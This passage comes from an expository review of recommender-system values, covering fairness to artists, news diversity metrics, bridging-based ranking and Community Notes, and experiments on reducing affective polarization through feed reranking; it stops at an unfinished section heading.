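Either alternative reduces average relevance for listeners by less than 1%. The loss is larger when the artists' relevances are further apart. With relevances of 0.9 and 0.1, alternating would reduce the average from 0.633 to 0.5, a loss of 21%. Exact proportionality would be impossible in that case, since A would get only 67% of the attention even if it always ranked first.

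Three measures that Ekstrand and colleagues describe give different results for the fixed order. Demographic parity requires equal exposure for two groups regardless of relevance, so the fixed order would fail if A and B stood for the groups. It would also fail a measure by Asia Biega and colleagues, which requires attention in proportion to relevance. But Fernando Diaz and colleagues compare a system with an ideal that picks at random among the orders that respect relevance. Since 0.51 is more than 0.49, only one order qualifies, and the fixed order counts as perfectly fair. If human raters had marked both artists "relevant", the same measure would require an even split.

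The proportional rule also has a loophole because Biega and colleagues add up attention and relevance over all requests before comparing them. A system could give B the right total by playing B's music to people who dislike it. Diaz and colleagues prevent this by checking each request separately, but that is hard for recommendations because each user's needs are more or less unique.

All the measures that rely on relevance also depend on the system's predictions of it. If a system underestimates how much people would like B, perhaps because few have had the chance to hear B, it can distribute attention exactly in proportion to predicted relevance and still be unfair.

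### Spotify's fair playlist

In music, a few stars get most of the attention, a pattern economists call superstar economics. Spotify needs both listeners and artists, and less popular artists may leave if nobody finds them. Stray and colleagues report in the 2021 agenda that the company adopted a music-specific definition of fairness, under which a playlist is fair if it contains songs from artists at different levels of popularity.

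One way to measure how widely a set of songs is spread across artists of different popularity is to sort the artists into popularity bands, count the songs from each band and add up the square roots of the counts. Because of the square root, each additional song from the same band adds less to the score. Ten songs by superstars would score $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, five by superstars and five by unknowns would score $2\sqrt{5}\approx4.5$, and two from each of five bands would score $5\sqrt{2}\approx7.1$.

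This definition is easy to compute but covers only popularity. A playlist that mixed famous and obscure artists would satisfy it even if all of them were men. In a study of Spotify that Ekstrand and colleagues cite, male artists dominated both the music the service chose and the music listeners chose. The definition also protects obscure artists only as a group, so a system could satisfy it by repeatedly recommending the same few obscure artists.

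In *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018) examined how much listeners would lose if the service gave more weight to this kind of fairness. They compared several recommendation rules by estimating from existing data what would have happened under each, instead of testing each on live users. A common way to do this is to reweight past records. If the old system showed a playlist to one kind of user 10% of the time and the new rule would do so 30% of the time, each record of the playlist being shown to that kind of user counts three times.

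Rules that combined relevance and fairness made the service substantially fairer to artists without a noticeable decline in listeners' satisfaction. Mehrotra and colleagues also proposed a personalized rule that accounts for each listener's tolerance for less popular music. These results are estimates from past behaviour, so they cannot show whether listeners would tire of the change after a year or whether more artists would stay.

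A 2024 experiment by Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues, which asked listeners directly, supports the same conclusion. They tested two techniques for promoting less popular music, and neither reduced satisfaction. One made the recommendations less familiar, which gave listeners more of a sense of discovery, and that could in turn make them more satisfied.

### Topics, sources and viewpoints

Promoting unknown artists can be fairer to them and also give listeners more variety. But fairness is owed to the artists as providers, while companies usually pursue diversity for their users. In news, another reason for diversity is that democratic debate may depend on what people read.

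"Diversity" can refer to several properties of a feed, such as the variety of its sources, topics or viewpoints. Five articles from five newspapers, all in favour of a proposed rent cap, are diverse only in source. Five articles from one newspaper on rent, football, flu, trains and cooking are diverse only in topic. Two articles from the same newspaper, one for the rent cap and one against it, are diverse only in viewpoint.

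Evidence about one kind of diversity does not settle questions about the others. The Des Moines feed that the News Quality Initiative examined was short of sources. A review of algorithm audits cited in the 2022 synthesis found that a few outlets supply much of what appears in Google News and Apple News, while several audits that looked for echo chambers in news feeds found none.

Companies have mostly studied diversity because it tends to increase satisfaction and engagement, at least up to a point. This gives them a reason to make feeds less repetitive, but not obviously a reason to show people political arguments they dislike.

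### Four models of democracy

In 2019 Natali Helberger, the Amsterdam media-law scholar who helped organize the Dagstuhl workshop, argued that the right kind of diversity depends on what one expects of citizens. In the liberal model, people decide for themselves what to read, and a recommender helps them find it. In the participatory model, to take part in public life, they need to know about important common issues, even ones they would not have chosen. In the deliberative model, they should consider competing arguments calmly and on equal terms. In the critical model, a recommender should challenge the status quo by giving more room to people whom the media usually neglect.

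Sanne Vrijenhoek, Helberger and colleagues then proposed five metrics based on these models. *Calibration* measures how closely the topics and difficulty of the articles match what the reader usually reads. *Fragmentation* measures how much the recommended stories differ between readers. *Affect* measures how emotional the articles are, *representation* how they balance different viewpoints, and *alternative voices* how much they feature people from minority groups.

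Whether a higher score on any of these metrics is better depends on the model of democracy. High fragmentation is fine in the liberal model, but in the participatory and deliberative models people should see some of the same news. Emotional articles are undesirable in the deliberative model but useful in the critical one, because anger can draw attention to injustice.

Representation can be calculated much like fairness to artists, by comparing a slate's mix with a target mix. Suppose a reader's slate has eight articles for the rent cap and two against. The reader's past reading was also 80% in favour, while the public is 60% in favour. The distance below is the share of articles that would have to change to reach the target.

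| Model | Target, for and against | Distance from the slate |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 80–20, as in the reader's past choices | 0 |
| Participatory | 60–40, as among the public | 0.2 |
| Deliberative | 50–50 | 0.3 |
| Critical | 40–60, reversing the public balance | 0.4 |

(Vrijenhoek and colleagues apply calibration to topics and style, and the liberal row extends it to viewpoints.) The same slate is ideal under one model and furthest from the target under another. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's announcement that it has improved "diversity" unless the company names the target.

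These metrics are closer to what media scholars care about than the usual industry measure, which is how similar items are to one another, but they are harder to compute. A system can much more easily detect that two articles are about rent than tell which side each supports or whether the people quoted belong to a minority. Readers also may not notice how diverse their recommendations are. In an experiment cited in the 2022 synthesis, people could adjust the diversity of their news, but how diverse they thought it was did not correlate with how diverse it was.

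The Dagstuhl workshop did not choose among the models, which leaves news organizations free to follow their own editorial missions but gives engineers no number to optimize. In their manifesto, the participants concluded that diversity means different things in different disciplines and that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers would have to re-examine it together. Besides the safe harbour for research with industry data, they recommended interdisciplinary research, a stronger role for public values in news recommenders, a meaningful framework for governing those recommenders, and funding for a joint laboratory to build reference systems.

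### Why diversity belongs to the slate

Diversity is a property of a set of articles. An article against a rent cap adds diversity to a slate of articles that support the cap, but not to a slate of articles that already oppose it. A ranking system that scores each item separately therefore cannot represent diversity properly, however good its classifiers are.

Maximal marginal relevance, a method from 1998, works around this by filling the slate one place at a time. After each choice, it scores the remaining items by

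$$\lambda\cdot\text{relevance}-(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{similarity to the closest item already chosen}$$

Suppose the system has already chosen an article in favour of the rent cap. The next candidates are another article in favour, with relevance 0.85 and similarity 0.9 to the first, and one against, with relevance 0.70 and similarity 0.2. With $\lambda=0.7$, they score 0.325 and 0.43, so the opposing article goes second. If the first article had been against the cap, the one in favour could have gone second instead.

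This method is quick but may miss the best combination. Checking every combination is impractical because there are about $2.5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose ten items from 500 candidates. A single slate may also be too small a unit for judging diversity, since a reader could get one side of an argument on Monday and the other on Thursday. Stray and colleagues suggest in the 2022 synthesis that reinforcement learning could be used to plan diversity over days or weeks.

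### Seven steps to a more diverse feed

Stray and colleagues use political diversity in news to illustrate how a large company might build a value into its recommender. The company is imaginary, and the example is a composite of their experience. The company wants readers to understand several political perspectives, in line with the deliberative model.

1. The team researches side effects. It studies earlier attempts to create tolerance by exposing people to other groups, including the failures, and tests whether its own users react against opposing articles. It also sets limits on how far other metrics may fall.
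2. It develops a metric. Human raters judge whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and their answers train a model to judge new sets.
3. It compares designs, such as linking to other viewpoints below each article or changing the ranking. In the example, it changes the ranking.
4. It builds the model into the ranking system, which now has to assess lists as well as items.
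5. It tests the change on past data and then on small groups of users. If engagement or another metric drops, the teams affected negotiate over whether the extra diversity is worth it.
6. It sets guardrails, which limit how much diversity any later change to the product may cost.
7. It keeps monitoring the feed for faults, collects new ratings to keep the model accurate, and uses surveys and interviews to find out whether readers are becoming more tolerant.

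The plan assumes that the feed lacks diversity and that more diversity would make people more tolerant. The evidence on both is mixed. Research cited in the synthesis suggests that news algorithms choose about as varied a set of articles as human editors do, and that social media users see more news sources than other people, though also more partisan ones. A team that takes the research in the first step seriously might therefore decide not to continue.

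Guardrails would have helped with the common problem of one team unknowingly undoing another's improvements to a feed. But a guardrail protects a metric even if the metric no longer serves its purpose, a danger familiar from Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric. The surveys in the last step are therefore essential, but they are also the slowest and most expensive part to maintain.

### FD Mediagroep

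The 2021 agenda mentions that FD Mediagroep, which publishes the Dutch business newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, changed its recommender's objective so that people would read more timely and fresh articles. The company was also interested in coverage, the proportion of articles that the system recommends to at least one reader.

Feng Lu, Anca Dumitrache and David Graus described the work in 2020. They ran two online studies with more than 1,200 users over about six weeks. The personalized recommender covered more articles and led to more varied reading than the editors' ranking, which was the same for everyone. They then added a re-ranking step that favoured fresher articles. Users read more of these, and the recommendations were no less accurate.

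FD Mediagroep's aims were much easier to measure than productive disagreement. The metrics could be computed from article dates and counts of which articles the system recommended, so nobody had to train raters or predict their judgement. The project also made no claim about tolerance. This narrower scope probably made it easier to finish, but the metrics leave out most of what Helberger's models are about. Coverage, for instance, can reach 100% even if each reader sees only one subject, as long as different readers see different subjects. It measures whether a journalist's work reaches anyone at all, so it is closer to fairness to providers than to diversity of viewpoints.

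### Evaluating recommenders for everyone they affect

More recently, *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) adds several groups to those whose interests count, beyond consumers, providers and the company that runs the system. In music, a songwriter may earn royalties when someone else's recording is recommended, and a concert venue may sell more tickets. A system that suggests books to teachers also affects the pupils who read them. Regulators have an interest too, for instance in preventing discrimination in hiring.

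Burke and colleagues want evaluators to work out what each group values, turn those values into goals, and then find ways to measure them. An artist might care about royalties, recognition and places on playlists, while a listener might want enjoyment or to learn about music. Evaluation is less demanding than optimization because a company can check all of these without putting them into its ranking formula.

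*Equity by Design* (2026) highlights differences within the groups. Some consumers are harder to serve than others, and items vary in quality, price and strategic importance to the platform. Real platforms also recommend several items at once and must stay profitable, so their decisions are more complicated than the choice between artists A and B.

Companies' interests can be hard for outsiders to see. Burke and colleagues found a statement at the bottom of a Spotify page that the cost of content, or whether Spotify can make money from it, may influence some recommendations. They consider even this limited disclosure rare. Standard research datasets contain little or no information about anyone except consumers, so academics often cannot calculate how a recommender distributes income among artists. Platforms may also withhold details because they fear that providers will misrepresent their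 work to rank higher.

Burke and colleagues also criticize the fairness metrics that Ekstrand and colleagues collected, because researchers generally devised them without consulting the people concerned. Artists A and B might prefer alternating places, attention in proportion to relevance, or a guaranteed minimum audience, and the mathematics of exposure cannot determine which they prefer. According to research that Burke and colleagues cite, industry practitioners have little freedom to consult stakeholders widely, even when they think it would be valuable.

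## Reducing hostility between political groups as an objective

Jonathan Stray treated hostility between political groups as a separate problem from a lack of diverse viewpoints, because a feed can contain every viewpoint in a debate and still leave its readers disliking the people who disagree with them. A company that wants to reduce polarization first has to decide which kind to reduce.

### Disagreement, dislike and radicalization

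*Issue polarization* is the distance between groups on policy, such as gun control. *Affective polarization* is dislike and distrust of people who support the opposing side. The two don't always occur together. Neighbours may disagree about abortion and still trust each other, while supporters of two parties with similar programmes may loathe each other. Radicalization, described earlier, affects far fewer people and can end in violence.

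*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (2023), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri, explains that disagreement turns into dislike when people can no longer change what they think or say without losing important relationships or part of their identity. The essay recommends that platforms begin with this dislike, known as affective polarization, since it can grow long before violence breaks out. But some researchers have found little evidence that it makes people support violence or undemocratic practices, so reducing it might not make a country safer.

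Researchers usually measure this hostility with a *feeling thermometer*, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. In the United States, the average gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, which is a useful comparison for judging the size of experimental effects.

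### Better conflict

In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021), Stray argued that social media could be a useful place to intervene in polarization, though he did not think it was a primary driver of polarization at the level of whole countries. He took his aim from conflict transformation, an approach used by professional peacebuilders, who regard conflict as a normal part of how societies change and try to make it less destructive instead of ending it. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (2021), Stray gave democracy as an example, because people vote instead of hitting each other with sticks. He said that after a good argument, people understand where they disagree and still respect each other.

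A company that aimed for less disagreement could succeed by hiding complaints about real injustices, which would suit whoever was in power. The Knight essay calls the suppression of all conflict "authoritarian pacification". It also argues that platforms are not equipped to judge which political movements are in the right, and that nobody should give them that power. It proposes instead that platforms reward constructive ways of arguing, whoever uses them.

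Stray considered three places to intervene. One is moderation, which determines what content is available. Its effect is limited because most divisive posts break no rule. Another is the interface. When researchers in one study replaced the "like" button with a "respect" button, more people clicked it on arguments they disagreed with but thought were sound. On a Reddit science forum, a three-line notice about what was appropriate nearly halved the number of comments that moderators had to delete.

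The remaining place to intervene is ranking. Hundreds of studies have found that contact between groups reduces prejudice, which suggests showing people more content from the other side. In an experiment by Levy, Facebook users who subscribed to news outlets from the opposing side became about one degree less polarized. But contact on social media is often hostile. A speaker Stray heard at a peacebuilding conference summed up the problem as "unmediated chat polarizes". Stray therefore suggested ranking for both diversity and civility. A classifier like those platforms already use against bullying could pick out the other side's more reasonable posts.

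Stray doubted that this or any other specific proposal would work, since nobody was known to have tried one at scale and conflicts differ so much between countries. He mainly recommended measuring polarization continuously, for instance with the feeling thermometer, and having managers consult the results when they change a product. Eventually a company might predict how particular posts would affect hostility and include the prediction in the ranking objective. He called this "kind of a scary thought". But dividing people is an effective way to engage them, and a system that maximizes engagement may learn to do it unless its objective includes a penalty for it.

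### Approval from both sides

A year later Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed a different kind of score in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). Bridging-based ranking would reward posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics. Ovadya argued that because attention brings money and power, politicians and journalists have an incentive to produce whatever the ranking distributes. A chronological feed rewards those who post most often. Letting people choose their own algorithms may improve what they see, but does little to change what politicians and journalists gain from being divisive.

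In practice this usually means *diverse approval*, or ranking items by how far people who normally disagree all approve of them. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) explain in *Bridging Systems* that a positive reaction counts as approval, even from someone who disputes the substance.

Suppose 90% of one side and 10% of the other like post A, while 55% of each side like post B.

| | Approval on side 1 | Approval on side 2 | Average of the two | Lower of the two |
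|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Post B | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

A personalized engagement ranking would show post A to side 1, since 90% is more than 55%, and post B to side 2. Ranking by the average puts B slightly ahead for everybody, but only if the sides count equally. If side 1 has 60% of users and the system averages over all users, A gets 58% and ranks first. Ranking each post by the lower of its two figures puts B far ahead whatever the sizes of the groups. This method is known as max-min agreement, and *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes its use on statements from Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

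Max-min agreement is easy to explain, but someone has to define the groups. Disapproval from any one group is also enough to give a post a low score, so the more groups the designers recognize, the fewer posts will score well.

### How Community Notes differs

Twitter avoided defining groups in Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, which it began testing in January 2021. Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. An early version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, which coordinated groups could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful, as

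$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is how favourably people rate notes in general, and $i_u$ is how lenient this user is. The user's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's is $f_n$, so their product is high when the two match. The system learns both viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without asking users which party they support. The note's score is $i_n$, its helpfulness beyond what viewpoints and leniency explain.

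If A and B were notes, the system might place the two sides at viewpoints +1 and −1. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and all users are equally lenient, note A fits exactly with a viewpoint of 0.4 and a score of 0, because 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Note B fits with a viewpoint of 0 and a score of 0.05.

In this simple case, the score ranks notes as an average that counts both sides equally would, so it penalises A much less than max-min agreement does. Its advantage is that it corrects for who happened to rate the note. If nine in ten of A's raters came from side 1, 82% of its ratings would be favourable, but its score would still be 0. The real system also makes high scores harder to get, because it attributes as much of the ratings as possible to viewpoint before attributing any to a note's helpfulness.

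Viewpoints in this model lie on a continuous scale, so nobody has to decide where one group ends and another begins. However, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. A careless rater then counts for as much as a careful one. Meta has adopted a similar principle. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company publishes a note when enough contributors who normally disagree find it helpful, and it counts people's ratings only once they have submitted ten.

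Community Notes is good evidence that a large platform can run a bridging system. Notes selected this way made people less likely to reshare the posts they were attached to. But raters judge only whether a note is helpful, which is a narrower question than whether they like a post. Likes can express loyalty or amusement, so a feed that applied the same formula to likes might promote posts for something quite different from helpfulness.

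### Anger, minority causes and cat videos

Some of the most serious objections to bridging come from people who think society needs more conflict over certain issues. Suppose post C is a calm, accurate account of discrimination against a minority, and 80% of side 1 and 20% of side 2 approve of it. Max-min agreement gives it a score of 20%, well below post B. Its writers could not raise the score by being more polite, because side 2 objects to the cause.

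Hendrix put a related criticism to Stray, that worrying about polarization distracts from racial injustice and the erosion of democracy. Stray largely accepted the premise, but said that a working democracy needs both justice and peace. Peacebuilders speak of a "just peace", in which people address the injustices behind a conflict so that it does not restart. He also thought neither side could make progress towards justice without understanding the other's concerns.

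This is a reasonable defence of conflict transformation, but it does not solve the problem with post C. Approval depends on a post's content as well as its tone, so rewarding diverse approval puts unpopular causes at a disadvantage even when their supporters argue constructively. Penalizing hostile language would not affect post C, but it could demote an angry post about the same discrimination, even if the anger was justified. Ovadya acknowledges that a heavy-handed version of bridging could hamper activism, and calls for research on how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict at the scale of a platform.

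Bridging can also reward harmful agreement. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of people on the left and right who share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. A post expressing that prejudice could win approval from both sides, so designers may need additional rules about which kinds of agreement to reward.

The complaint about bland content is easier to answer. If 80% of each side like a cat video, it scores higher than all three posts above, and a feed full of such videos would have high bridging scores without improving anyone's politics. It might also leave people short of news, as Rohin Shah had feared when he discussed bridging in the comments on the 2019 forum essay. Designers can prevent this by making political posts compete only with other political posts, so that a cat video never replaces a story about immigration.

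Other critics object to companies engineering people's feelings at all. Ovadya and Stray reply that no ranking is neutral, since even a chronological feed affects which kinds of people and posts succeed. This shows that a platform cannot avoid influencing its users, but not that less hostility is the right goal. The methods could also be used to increase hostility, because anyone who can identify the posts that reduce it can probably find those that increase it.

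Finally, reducing dislike between political groups does not guarantee a lower risk of violence. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an experiment in which one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence. A company that optimized only for feeling thermometer scores would have considered that intervention a success.

### Leaving Facebook in two countries

The experiments in which people left Facebook are often cited as evidence on polarization. Leaving made Americans slightly less polarized, but it made people in Bosnia and Herzegovina more hostile to other ethnic groups, whom some of them rarely met offline. The American experiment ran before the 2018 midterm elections, and the Bosnian one ran around the annual commemoration of the genocide.

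Metzler and Garcia (2023) suggest in *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* that the people from other groups whom Bosnians met on Facebook were probably fairly moderate. For Americans, leaving Facebook presumably reduced exposure to political hostility more than it reduced friendly contact.

The American and Bosnian results may conflict less than they seem to. Metzler and Garcia write that affective polarization fell in the United States, but Stray says the American study measured how far apart people were on issues such as abortion and gun control. Allcott and colleagues reported that polarization on policy issues fell but dislike of the other party did not change by a statistically significant amount, which is closer to Stray's description. The Bosnian experiment measured feelings about ethnic groups. As with well-being, neither result isolates the effect of ranking.

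### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Experiments that change only the feed are more informative. The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram also tried removing reshares, removing political advertisements, and restoring chronological order, but none of these changes detectably affected polarization. One possible reason is that they affected hostile posts only indirectly.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) targeted posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes. Its method followed *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into ranking objectives. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure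 to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the procedure in detail. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that had at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users completed the experiment. They installed a browser extension that left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven. Among 727 participants, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen treatment group, which saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Among the other 529, it added flagged posts that matched the politics of those in the treatment group, raising their exposure to such posts by 23%. The table shows the effects compared with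 ordinary feeds, on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while using X | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while using X | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The two halves of the experiment produced opposite results, which makes it more convincing. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.11-degree improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. The researchers also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and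 the effect would probably be smaller among users who see less politics.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares. This gives companies only limited reassurance, because people reshared 0.46% of posts in the less hostile feed and 0.74% in the ordinary one, and the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was due to chance.

### Five alternatives over six months

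The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such changes would work over a longer period and on several platforms. Stray's team chose three of its five rankings through a competition among researchers. Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap on the feeling thermometer narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Participants became warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own. Their trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but there was practically no effect on well-being.

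Two of the rankings individually produced statistically significant reductions in polarization. The first moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning and moved down posts with insults and moral outrage, which reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. The second added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources, up to 15% of the feed, and reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. A version of the first ranking that only moved up the constructive posts had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, but the experiment could not reliably distinguish the two versions.

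The ranking closest to Ovadya's proposal replaced political posts with other political posts that a language model predicted average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Its estimated effect was also a reduction, but not a statistically significant one. This is only a partial test of bridging, because the system used a model's predictions of approval instead of real reactions from the two sides.

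Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. News knowledge did not change significantly either, even among people who saw additional news. These results don't suggest that the rankings left people less informed, but participants spent too little time in the altered feeds to be sure.

The overall polarization result calls for some caution because the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. The result agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' experiment and with Levy's, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

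Less hostility did not always mean less use of the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, although the diverse-approval ranking reduced it there.

### Bluesky

A trial on Bluesky, a smaller network where people can use feeds built by people outside the company, measured a different outcome. The trial, reported in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, another was chronological, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users. People with the third feed saw less moralized and emotional content about political groups, and judged more accurately how others normally talk about politics.

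This supports the view that feeds can make opponents seem more hostile than they are. Correcting that impression might reduce dislike, but people could form more accurate beliefs about political discussion without feeling warmer towards the other party.

### Small effects that may or may not last

Piccardi and colleagues compare their two-degree effect with about three years of rising polarization in the United States. On the same basis, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reversed about two and a half years' worth. These comparisons make the effects sound larger than they would feel to any one person, who might now rate the other party at 27 degrees instead of 25. The figures also measure different things, since Piccardi and colleagues report warmth towards the other party and Stray and colleagues report the gap between the parties. Other techniques for reducing polarization have a larger average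 effect, 5.4 degrees according to a 2025 review, but most are single sessions and it is doubtful how long their effects last.

An altered ranking can keep affecting people for as long as a company uses it. Stray and colleagues note that people usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so an effect still present near the end of their experiment would probably continue. It is unknown whether the effect would last after people returned to the ordinary feed, because participants answered the final survey while the extension was still changing what they saw. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people only one day after their experiment ended, and by then the effects on anger and sadness were no longer statistically significant.

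Changing the ranking for all users could have a larger effect, because the change would also cover phones and could influence what people post. Ovadya's argument was mainly about politicians and journalists, who might become less divisive if hostility stopped bringing them an audience. To test this, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities and compare what their members wrote.

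## Which values, and who decides

If a feed reduces political hostility, its operator may lose some engagement and an activist may lose some of their audience. Experiments can measure these losses, but they cannot determine whether less hostility is worth them. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues began with the more modest question of which values belong in the discussion.

### How the list came about

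Stray and colleagues started from four existing compilations: a survey of AI ethics policy documents, a large BBC study of its users, the IEEE 7010 collection of well-being measures, and an IEEE process for designing systems ethically. They merged these and added a set of global "techno-moral virtues" collected by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, along with values from the feminist ethic of care, which stresses responsibilities to particular people, and from African philosophies that emphasize the bonds between people. They also added by hand a few known problems with recommenders, such as polarization.

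The Partnership on AI then surveyed about 40 people from its member organizations. According to the preprint, each person chose a type of recommender, such as social media or news, and rated how important each value was for it. The same people discussed the values in small groups at a workshop. In the journal version, Stray and colleagues don't mention the ratings. They describe one survey before the workshop that recorded who the participants were and another afterwards that collected suggestions. They say they added every value mentioned in the workshop transcripts or in the readings participants recommended, then merged and edited the entries over several rounds.

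Of the 29 participants who identified themselves, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. Almost everyone at the workshop was based in the United States. Stray and colleagues had expected this bias and included the wider ethical traditions to offset it. That probably made the list broader, but reading about African philosophy is different from consulting people in Africa, who could have objected to how the authors defined a value. Ordinary users influenced the list mainly through the BBC study.

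The preprint lists 31 values, and the journal version adds a 32nd, entertainment. Its omission from the preprint was odd, since the list was meant to cover film and music services. For each value, Stray and colleagues suggest ways to measure it and designs that might promote it.

| Value | Example of an indicator | Example of a design |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Agreement with "I feel in control of my news feed" | Settings for adjusting recommendations |
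| Connection | Whether people have friends with whom they can share joys and sorrows | Recommending people and groups with similar interests |
| Tradition and history | Percentage of content that is locally produced | Promoting cultural events |
| Progress | The UN's Human Development Index | None known |

A team could compute the share of local content today and ask the question about control next week. The Human Development Index combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income, so a change to a feed is unlikely to affect it noticeably. Progress and tradition did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms in the survey or the literature, but Stray and colleagues kept them because these values vary considerably in importance between cultures.

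### Values or harms

Some people asked why the synthesis was about values when harms seemed more urgent. Stopping a feed from contributing to depression, for example, might matter more than making contented users happier. In the preprint, Stray and colleagues replied that the difference can be just wording, since a recommender that harms people is failing to serve something they value. But they also considered a list of harms too narrow, because a widely used set of principles in medical ethics includes doing good as well as avoiding harm, and a ranking formula needs something to maximize.

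The choice of words affects regulation. The EU's Digital Services Act, still a proposal when the preprint appeared, required very large platforms to assess certain risks every year and reduce them. Stray and colleagues point out that this approach covers only harms, and that companies usually reduce risks after building a system. By contrast, one German law sets a positive goal by obliging platforms to meet certain requirements for diverse content.

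If everything is framed as a value, a weighted sum can let a little more entertainment for a million people outweigh a serious injury to one person. A rule against a specific harm can forbid that trade. Stray and colleagues leave room for such rules when they suggest that some rights may need protection from other people's preferences. A company probably needs firm limits for the worst harms and objectives for everything else.

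### A list without an order

Stray and colleagues did not rank the values. They wanted to give existing discussions a reasonably broad common basis, not to set priorities for the whole world. A ranking by about 40 professionals, nearly all in one country, would have had little authority.

The projects distinguish values that people pursue for their own sake from values that are mostly means. Bioethicists often treat autonomy, doing good and justice as basic. Privacy, control, transparency and accountability seem to get much of their importance from serving these basic values. In practice, if control matters because it serves autonomy, a settings menu that nobody opens has achieved very little, however well designed.

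But the list does not resolve the conflicts among its values. If people can say anything they like, others may feel threatened. Respect for privacy suggests that a platform should not try to infer who has a disease, even though an early warning might help that person. Ranking privacy above usefulness, or the reverse, would not settle such cases, because engineers need to know how much of one to give up for how much of the other. The synthesis's seven-step example of building political diversity into a news feed avoids this problem by starting after someone has chosen diversity.

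### Testing a measure of control

Once a company has chosen a value, it needs a good way to measure it. Stray and colleagues want measures to be valid, reliable, fair and legitimate. In their table, control, for example, includes being able to revise one's preferences, customize recommendations, request new ones, and decide how one's own posts are shared. A platform could measure control by asking people how strongly they agree with the statement "I feel in control of my news feed".

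Validity has several parts. The question is plausible on its face, but it covers only part of the concept of control because it omits what happens to a person's own posts. Its answers should also agree with other accepted measures of control. It does worst on this test, because people like settings that do nothing and can overlook the effects of settings that work. Finally, the answers should differ from those to a question about general satisfaction, or the question only duplicates a measure the company already has.

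Another indicator in the table comes from a psychological scale with statements such as "Other people usually control my life". A bad month at work could easily affect people's answers more than a new settings menu would.

The platform could check reliability by asking the same people again a week later, without changing anything in between, and by trying several wordings of the question. It makes no sense here to check whether different raters agree, as researchers often do, because only the user knows how in control they feel.

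Fairness is harder to check because demographic groups tend to answer survey questions differently. A gap between older and younger users' scores might reflect how they use the scale rather than how much control they have. A good average could also hide people who get no use from the settings, such as blind users whose screen readers cannot read the menu.

Legitimacy means that the people affected accept both the measure and the way the company arrived at it. People might trust only one of two measures that predict an outcome equally well. A company can publish its method, invite outside auditors or let users help choose the question.

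A sensible solution would combine the survey question with a test of the setting. If someone asks for less football, the team can compare the number of football posts in the next hundred with the number in the previous hundred. A drop from 20 to two would show that the setting works, even if the user hasn't noticed. The survey would show whether people feel in control, which Stray and colleagues also consider necessary.

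### Putting the objective to a vote

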